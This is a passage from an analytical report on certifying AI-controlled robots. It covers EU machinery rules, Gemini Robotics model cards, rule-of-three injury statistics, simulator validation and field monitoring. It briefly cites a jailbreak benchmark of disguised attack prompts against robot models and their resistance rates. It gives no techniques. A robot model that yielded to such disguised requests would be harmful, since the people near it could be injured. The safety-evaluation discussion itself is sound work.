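The last row leaves a gap because the regulation exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines. The exemption is sensible for someone who repairs a lawnmower, but it also means that nobody has to assess a home robot after its owner installs a new model.

Manufacturers remain responsible for an update even if they call it "planned". They must correct, withdraw or recall a machine if they have reason to believe that it doesn't comply. They would also struggle to argue that they had planned an update but could not have foreseen its hazards. A vague plan to "improve the model from time to time" is the difficult case, because it might cover almost any new capability, even if nobody had assessed it.

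The regulation has separate rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from how the machine is meant to evolve. If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside body must take part in the assessment. A stop function that kept learning from near misses would clearly be covered. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that the maker trains once and then freezes, because the model came from machine learning but does not evolve in use.

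The regulation may not apply to some versions of the example robot. It excludes machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, which could include a prototype in the test cell. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. This second exclusion might apply to a home robot with Wi-Fi, although lawmakers probably had conventional appliances such as washing machines in mind.

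### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for AI in machinery in July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. These should apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the definition of substantial modification.

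In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) complain that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can meanwhile follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

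They are right about the standards, but the wait has causes besides moving machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements will apply from January 2027. The content of the rules is more uncertain than their timing, since EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

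### "Remain relevant"

Google DeepMind makes a claim resembling the reuse argument in its July 2026 model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2. It writes that earlier impact assessment and risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 "remain relevant" to the new model. Google's April card for ER 1.6 contains nearly the same sentence, also referring to the 1.5 generation.

The statement is probably true. The 1.5 generation already combined a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model, so hazards that arise between the two still exist. But a relevant analysis can be incomplete, and much has changed. ER 1.6 was based on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Parada reports that earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, while Gemini Robotics 2 can also make it walk and crouch. ER 2 can coordinate several robots and manage tasks that involve hundreds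 of decisions. An analysis of a humanoid working at a table would be unlikely to cover a fall on the way to the shelves, or the effects of one of two cooperating robots stopping.

Google DeepMind supplemented the old analysis with new safety tests on ER 2, including the agentic ones. But readers of the card cannot tell which of the old assumptions anyone has rechecked. A short table would solve this by listing what had changed since 1.5, which hazards each change affected and what new evidence covered them. The ban on safety-critical uses kept the same wording from one card to the next as the model gained abilities.

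A developer who wants to use ER 2 in the example robot should treat the earlier analysis as a starting list of hazards. The analysis supports at most the first premise, and only for the robots and tasks that Google DeepMind examined.

### A new body from 200 examples

The other case concerns a change of body. According to Parada, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different. Google DeepMind measured how well this worked on two robots that the model had not encountered in its main training:

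| Robot | Previous version's final success rate | On-Device 2's final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 33.3% | 75.6% |

This is a large improvement in learning, but it provides little evidence about safety. The examples that teach the model to do tasks with the new body don't show how hard the new arms can hit someone, how quickly they stop or where they could trap a finger. A heavier arm can make an existing speed limit unsafe, just as a heavier load can. The model still failed in 46.7% of attempts on one robot and 24.4% on the other, and the published graphs don't show whether those attempts ended in a harmless pause or a collision.

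Google DeepMind does not claim that the safeguards transfer with the skills. It tracked collision rates and movement quality on specific bodies, and it recommends dividing safety among the robot's layers, using mechanisms specific to the hardware. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, for the previous version, gave similar advice. Google DeepMind also says that it evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed robots, and that the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control are outside the scope of that work. The reuse argument therefore fails at its first premise for the walking robot in the example, because no one has shown that the safeguards were sufficient in any earlier use.

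Some evidence could still apply to a new robot body. If the reasoning model recognises a hot heater, it will probably do so with different arms too, as long as the new cameras give a similar view. The maker has to collect evidence about force, stopping and balance again, because it depends on the body. A good record of each safeguard's assumptions lets the maker quickly identify which ones need new tests, namely all those that depend on mass, reach, stopping time or camera position.

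Fast adaptation also makes it more tempting to skip those tests. When engineers needed months to move a model to a new robot, they could do the hazard analysis in the meantime. If the move takes an afternoon, the analysis becomes the slowest part of the project, and the robot will appear to work before the analysis is finished. The temptation is likely to grow, since Google DeepMind now says Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control "any type of robot".

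## How much testing and field experience can show

After a hazard analysis, a maker knows what it has to show, for example that its robot rarely spills hot drinks on people. The evidence comes from tests before release and experience afterwards. Robotics companies often summarise this evidence as a success rate, but a robot can complete a task in a dangerous way, or fail at it without endangering anyone. Serious injuries may also be so rare that none occur even in a long trial.

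### Success rates and harm rates

In the Mercedes-Benz proof of concept, the Apollo 2 robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success. Each attempt had four possible outcomes:

| | Nobody hurt | Someone hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | The bracket reaches the right container | The bracket reaches the right container, but the robot's elbow hits a worker on the way |
| Task not done | The bracket stays in the bin | The bracket falls on a worker's foot |

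A success rate is the total of the top row, and it gives no information about the right-hand column.

Even as a measure of success, 96% is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind also did not disclose how long the task took or the pace of the production line. If the robot handled a bracket every 30 seconds, a 4% failure rate would mean about 38 failures in an eight-hour shift. The danger would depend on whether the robot tried again by itself or a worker reached in to help.

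Success also varies greatly by task. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Sweeping failed most often, but failing to move the mug may well be more dangerous, because it could leave broken china on the floor.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) says that a robot's performance is usually recorded as simple success or failure, and proposes a way to compare robots on richer measures. These can still be misleading about safety. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) gave a robot 0 points if it never grasped an object and 0.25 if the object slipped from its grip. This scoring is sensible for measuring progress, but if the object is a cup of scalding tea, dropping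 it is much more dangerous than never grasping it. A maker therefore needs to score harm separately for every attempt, including the successful ones.

Some tests measure safety directly. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise attacks as normal requests. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. But these are rates per attack, so an analyst can't convert them into injuries per year without knowing how often people attack robots and how often a successful attack hurts someone.

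### The rule of three

Suppose a robot works for n hours and injures nobody. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. The rule of three gives the highest injury rate that is still reasonably consistent with its record:

1. Assume that injuries happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no injuries in n hours is then e^(−λn).
2. Find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, by setting e^(−λn) = 0.05.
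3. Taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, or about 3, so λ = 3/n.

If a robot runs for n hours without an accident, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its hourly accident rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no accidents in that time would be less than 5%. The same rule works for separate trials, as long as there are at least a few dozen. For instance, after 300 handovers without an accident, the upper bound is 1 accident per 100 handovers.

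If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, the rate at which the chance of seeing one event or none is 5%.

### Applying it to 400 hours

Under Eide and Holt's Levels of Earned Autonomy, a robot in a care home can be given more autonomy after 400 supervised hours with at most one intervention. With one intervention, the 95% upper confidence bound on the intervention rate is 4.74 ÷ 400, or about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the permitted rate of 0.25. Even with no interventions, the bound is 0.75, still three times the permitted rate.

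The chance of passing on the first attempt shows how weakly the test separates good robots from bad ones:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of at most one in 400 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 9% |

A robot that needs twice the permitted number of interventions passes about 40% of the time, and one that exactly meets the standard fails about 25% of the time. A robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention, or about 1,900 hours with one, to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at most 0.25.

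The requirement for correct fallback behaviour in 98% of cases has the same problem. To show that it meets this requirement, the robot would have to handle about 150 unexpected situations without an error. If only ten arose in 400 hours and the robot handled them all correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

The 400 hours are weakest as evidence about injuries. If no injuries occurred in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is 7.5 per 1,000 hours, or about 22 injuries a year for a robot working eight hours every day.

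### How many hours for a serious injury

Suppose a maker aims for at most one serious injury, meaning one that needs hospital treatment, per million hours of robot work. At that rate, a household that used its robot for two hours a day would have about a 1 in 137 chance of a serious injury over ten years, and 100,000 such households would have about 73 serious injuries a year in total. This is a lenient target for a household product. At ten per million hours, about one household in 14 would have a serious injury within ten years, which would be very hard to defend.

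By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes 3 million hours without a serious injury:

| Robots | Hours a day each | Time to reach 3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,027 years |
| 100 | 8 | About 10 years |
| 1,000 | 8 | 375 days |
| 100,000 | 2 | 15 days |

A large fleet in private homes collects the evidence fastest, but it exposes people in those homes to the risk of injury that the evidence is meant to help prevent. If the true rate were ten times the target, about 30 serious injuries would be expected in those 15 days.

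The software would also have to stay the same throughout. If 1,000 robots received a new model every three months, each version would run for about 730,000 hours in total. The best possible bound for one version would be about four serious injuries per million hours.

Smaller trials still work well for detecting high rates of harm. In the invented ranking of capabilities, there were 30 grave scalds a year per 1,000 robots in private homes. If each robot is used for two hours a day, that is about 41 per million hours. A year-long trial in 100 homes would have a 95% chance of at least one grave scald, so it would probably reveal a robot this dangerous before general release.

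A maker can also divide a rare accident into more common parts and test each part. For a dropped hot drink, it might show that:

- the robot drops a cup at most once in 1,000 hours, using 3,000 hours without a drop;
- the lid leaks in at most 2% of drops, using 150 drop tests without a leak;
- someone is within reach of the liquid at most 5% of the time, using 60 random checks that find nobody there.

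Multiplying the three limits gives a limit of one scald per million hours. With only 3,000 hours and some cheap tests, the maker can be at least 85% confident that all three limits hold. But the multiplication assumes that drops are no more likely when someone is near. If the robot drops cups only during handovers, someone is always near, and the limit rises to 20 scalds per million hours. The maker would also need a similar argument for every other serious accident, and the combined rate of all these accidents, including scalds, would have to meet the same target.

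### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated trials are cheap and can't hurt anyone, so they are an obvious way to add to the evidence from real trials. Their main weakness is that the simulator may be wrong in ways that no number of simulated trials will reveal. Badithela and colleagues therefore ran some trials both in simulation and on a real robot arm, and used the differences to correct the results of the other simulated trials.

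Their method, SureSim, adds two averages:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average covers all the simulated trials, and the second covers only the paired ones. For example, if the simulated average is 0.60 and the real robot scores on average 0.08 higher than the simulated one in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.68. The method also gives a confidence interval, which is valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest.

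The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a photograph. They tested two policies, which are trained networks that control a robot's movements. One had learned a single task, and the other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they trained further on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired evaluations and hundreds more simulated ones:

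| Policy and conditions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three of the same positions | About −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in one starting position, which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict the small differences among the easy ones. A maker therefore can't validate a simulator once and then rely on it for every later test.

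For the single-task policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval of that width is useful for estimating an average score but far too wide for estimating the risk of rare harm. If a task injures someone once in 10,000 attempts, 60 real trials have only about a 0.6% chance of including an injury. A simulator that left out this kind of injury would almost certainly match the real trials, leaving the method no discrepancy to correct.

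### A video model as a simulator

Building a conventional simulation of liquids, cloth or people is slow and difficult. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video-generating model instead. Google DeepMind trained its Veo 2 model further on robot data so that it predicts what four cameras will see if the robot makes a given movement. The robot's policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movement, and this repeats for eight seconds.

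The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot on five tasks. In familiar conditions, the system ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. When the team changed the scenes, the system correctly predicted that performance would fall least with extra objects on the table, more with a new background, and most with an unfamiliar object to pick up. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86.

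For the safety tests, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and watched what the policy did in the simulator. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on request with a pair of scissors still inside. The team reproduced both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is strong evidence that the video model can find real dangers, because one confirmed example is enough to show that a danger exists. It doesn't show how often the robot would hurt someone, since the team deliberately chose hazardous scenes. Finding no dangers would mean little, because the model still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Eight seconds is also too short for a blanket to catch fire on a heater.

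A newer video model predicts average success more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests it on six policies, with 90 matched sessions each. The model received the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged from the generated video whether the task had succeeded. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. But a simulator that never showed an injury could score just as well, because injuries are too rare to affect the average success rate. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers mostly collect and release data on successful outcomes, so video models may have had few accidents to learn from.

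### Predicting failures and choosing trials

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) predicts how a robot's policy will perform in changed conditions without simulating the task. The robot runs only in normal conditions, and software then edits its camera images to show, for example, a different background. An anomaly detector measures how unusual the edited images are for the policy. The more unusual they are, the worse the policy is expected to perform. Badithela and colleagues report that such predictions correlated strongly with real performance rankings.

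The method is practical for checking thousands of conditions, and its statistical guarantee limits how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real problem. The method also assumes that trouble looks unusual. That is plausible for a dark corridor but not for every hazard, since a heater often looks the same whether it is on or off.

Another option is to use earlier results to choose the next real trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with a limit of 100 real trials, choosing which camera position, table height and object position to test next. This can reveal weak points with fewer trials. However, the chosen trials are not a random sample of the robot's work, so an analyst can't simply apply the rule of three to them.

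All these methods help a maker compare versions and find faults before release. None can replace the 3 million hours, because simulated or predicted results are only as reliable as the real accident data available to check them.

### Monitoring robots in service

Monitoring continues the test after release. Near misses are especially useful because they are much more common than injuries. Suppose a fleet normally has 30 near misses in 10,000 hours, or six in 2,000 hours. A hundred home robots would work 2,000 hours in ten days. The maker could set a trigger at 11 near misses in that time:

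| True rate of near misses | Chance of reaching the trigger in ten days |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4% |
| Doubled | 65% |
| Tripled | 97% |

A bad software update could therefore show up within a few weeks. With the same fleet, detecting a change in an injury rate of one per million hours would take years. But near misses predict injuries only if they have the same causes, and a drop in near misses with adults may hide a rise in near misses with toddlers.

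The maker also has to define a near miss in terms a robot can record. Katranis and colleagues calculate a danger score from the distance between the robot and a person. The score is 1 when the person is within the robot's minimum safe distance and falls exponentially as the person moves farther away. That minimum is at least the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, so it would be at least 1.1 metres for the example robot, which walks at 1 metre per second and takes 1.1 seconds to stop.

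In one test, an industrial robot arm handed over an object once safely and once dangerously. The arm moved almost identically both times, so a score based on its speed was nearly the same. The score based on distance stayed high for much longer in the dangerous handover, where the person stood close from the start. A near-miss log should therefore record how long the danger lasted and keep the separate scores, since a total alone doesn't show the cause.

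Interventions are another early sign, but their number depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. If carers grow used to the robot and stop watching it, interventions will fall even though the robot is no safer. Staged tests, in which the robot approaches a dummy or receives a deliberately bad request, can check whether carers are still paying attention.

Some harm comes too late for either measure to capture. Sinha and colleagues point out that semantic mistakes tend to cause harm after a longer delay. A robot that leaves a blanket on a heater has had no near miss and needed no intervention, and its log may record the task as a success. Google says that ER 2 can detect failures in live video while a task is under way. This would help with a spilled drink, but a monitor that checks only whether the robot did what someone asked would not flag the blanket. The maker also needs reports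 from the household, linked to what the robot did in the preceding hours.

Monitoring also has to detect when the robot leaves its operating domain. The robot can record wet floors, poor light, heavy loads, new users and requests that match no analysed task. A sensible set of triggers might be:

| What the log shows | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury or a fire | Stop that task on every robot with the same software, and redo the analysis |
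| Near misses reach the trigger | Restrict the task until someone finds the cause |
| A condition outside the operating domain | The robot pauses safely or asks for help |
| The same unlisted request from many homes | Analyse it as a new task |

More detailed monitoring intrudes more on people's privacy. In their care home example, Eide and Holt use thermal and depth sensors, and allow ordinary colour video only to diagnose faults, for a limited time and with explicit authorisation. They cite research in which residents found ordinary cameras more intrusive. But a depth sensor can't capture the label on a bottle, so it may not show whether the robot brought the right medicine. Keeping only a few seconds of video around each near miss would be a fair compromise.

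### What the incident figures leave out

An injury rate needs a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as hours or deliveries, from the same robots. Two sets of figures on recent robots each provide only one of these. Eide and Holt cite 1.25 million hospital deliveries by Moxi robots but give no count of injuries or near misses. Wen's list of dangerous events with humanoids doesn't include the hours the robots worked.

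The upper bound on the rate of serious injuries depends heavily on the missing count. If there were none in 1.25 million deliveries, the bound would be 2.4 per million deliveries, and if there were ten, it would be almost 14 per million. Either figure would be informative about hospital deliveries, but neither would show how often a walking robot falls on someone, because Moxi runs on wheels.

Companies also have reasons not to volunteer bad news. The alleged near miss with a refrigerator at Figure became public through a lawsuit. The EU's incident-reporting rules for AI in machinery are not due until 2028. In elder care, better data may come from ROBOWELL, a research programme in Norway, Denmark and Sweden that runs until 2029. Eide and Holt hope to use its records of robots in care homes to revise their thresholds.

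A useful public report would give the hours of operation or number of tasks for each deployment stage and software version, and would count injuries, near misses and interventions separately. It should also include who was hurt, because ten injuries among toddlers call for a different response than ten among trained workers.

### Whether hours carry over to the next stage

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, and a move to a new stage can change the rate. Instead of discarding all the old hours, as Levels of Earned Autonomy would, an analyst can ask which causes of harm they tested. Suppose the example robot has worked 10,000 hours in a warehouse without a fall and now moves to a care home:

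| Evidence from the warehouse | Does it count in the care home? |
|---|---|
| The finger sensors hardly drifted | Yes, if the loads and cleaning are similar |
| The robot never fell on a level floor | Yes for empty corridors, no for a resident who grabs its arm |
| The robot detected people in dark clothes | Partly, because the cloth is similar but the postures are not |
| Nobody was hurt | No, because the workers could step aside |

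Memmesheimer and colleagues describe standard test objects that make the third row more precise. Safety testers use cylinders and cones to represent bodies and limbs, and cover some in a black material that reflects as little light as black corduroy trousers. A laser scanner that detects this material in a warehouse should detect it in a care home too. But these objects don't reproduce human movements such as swaying, sitting down suddenly or reaching for the robot. In trials of three robots, the team found that more realistic surroundings brought problems that uniform measurements only partly captured.

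Performance can carry over well when the task stays the same. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the robot's performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real Mercedes-Benz production line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). The model had a few weeks of additional training for the job. This is encouraging for a fixed sorting task, but Cardenas was describing performance, not injuries, and the surroundings changed much less than they would in a move from a factory to a home.

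Operating hours from an earlier site are most useful for making a prediction to test at the new one. If the warehouse had 30 near misses in 10,000 hours, the care home should have about three in its first 1,000 hours. If it has nine or more, the maker should stop relying on the warehouse figure, because the chance of that many would be less than 1% if the rate were unchanged. Three near misses would support using the warehouse figure to estimate how often near misses happen in the care home, but not how severe they are, because the residents are frailer.
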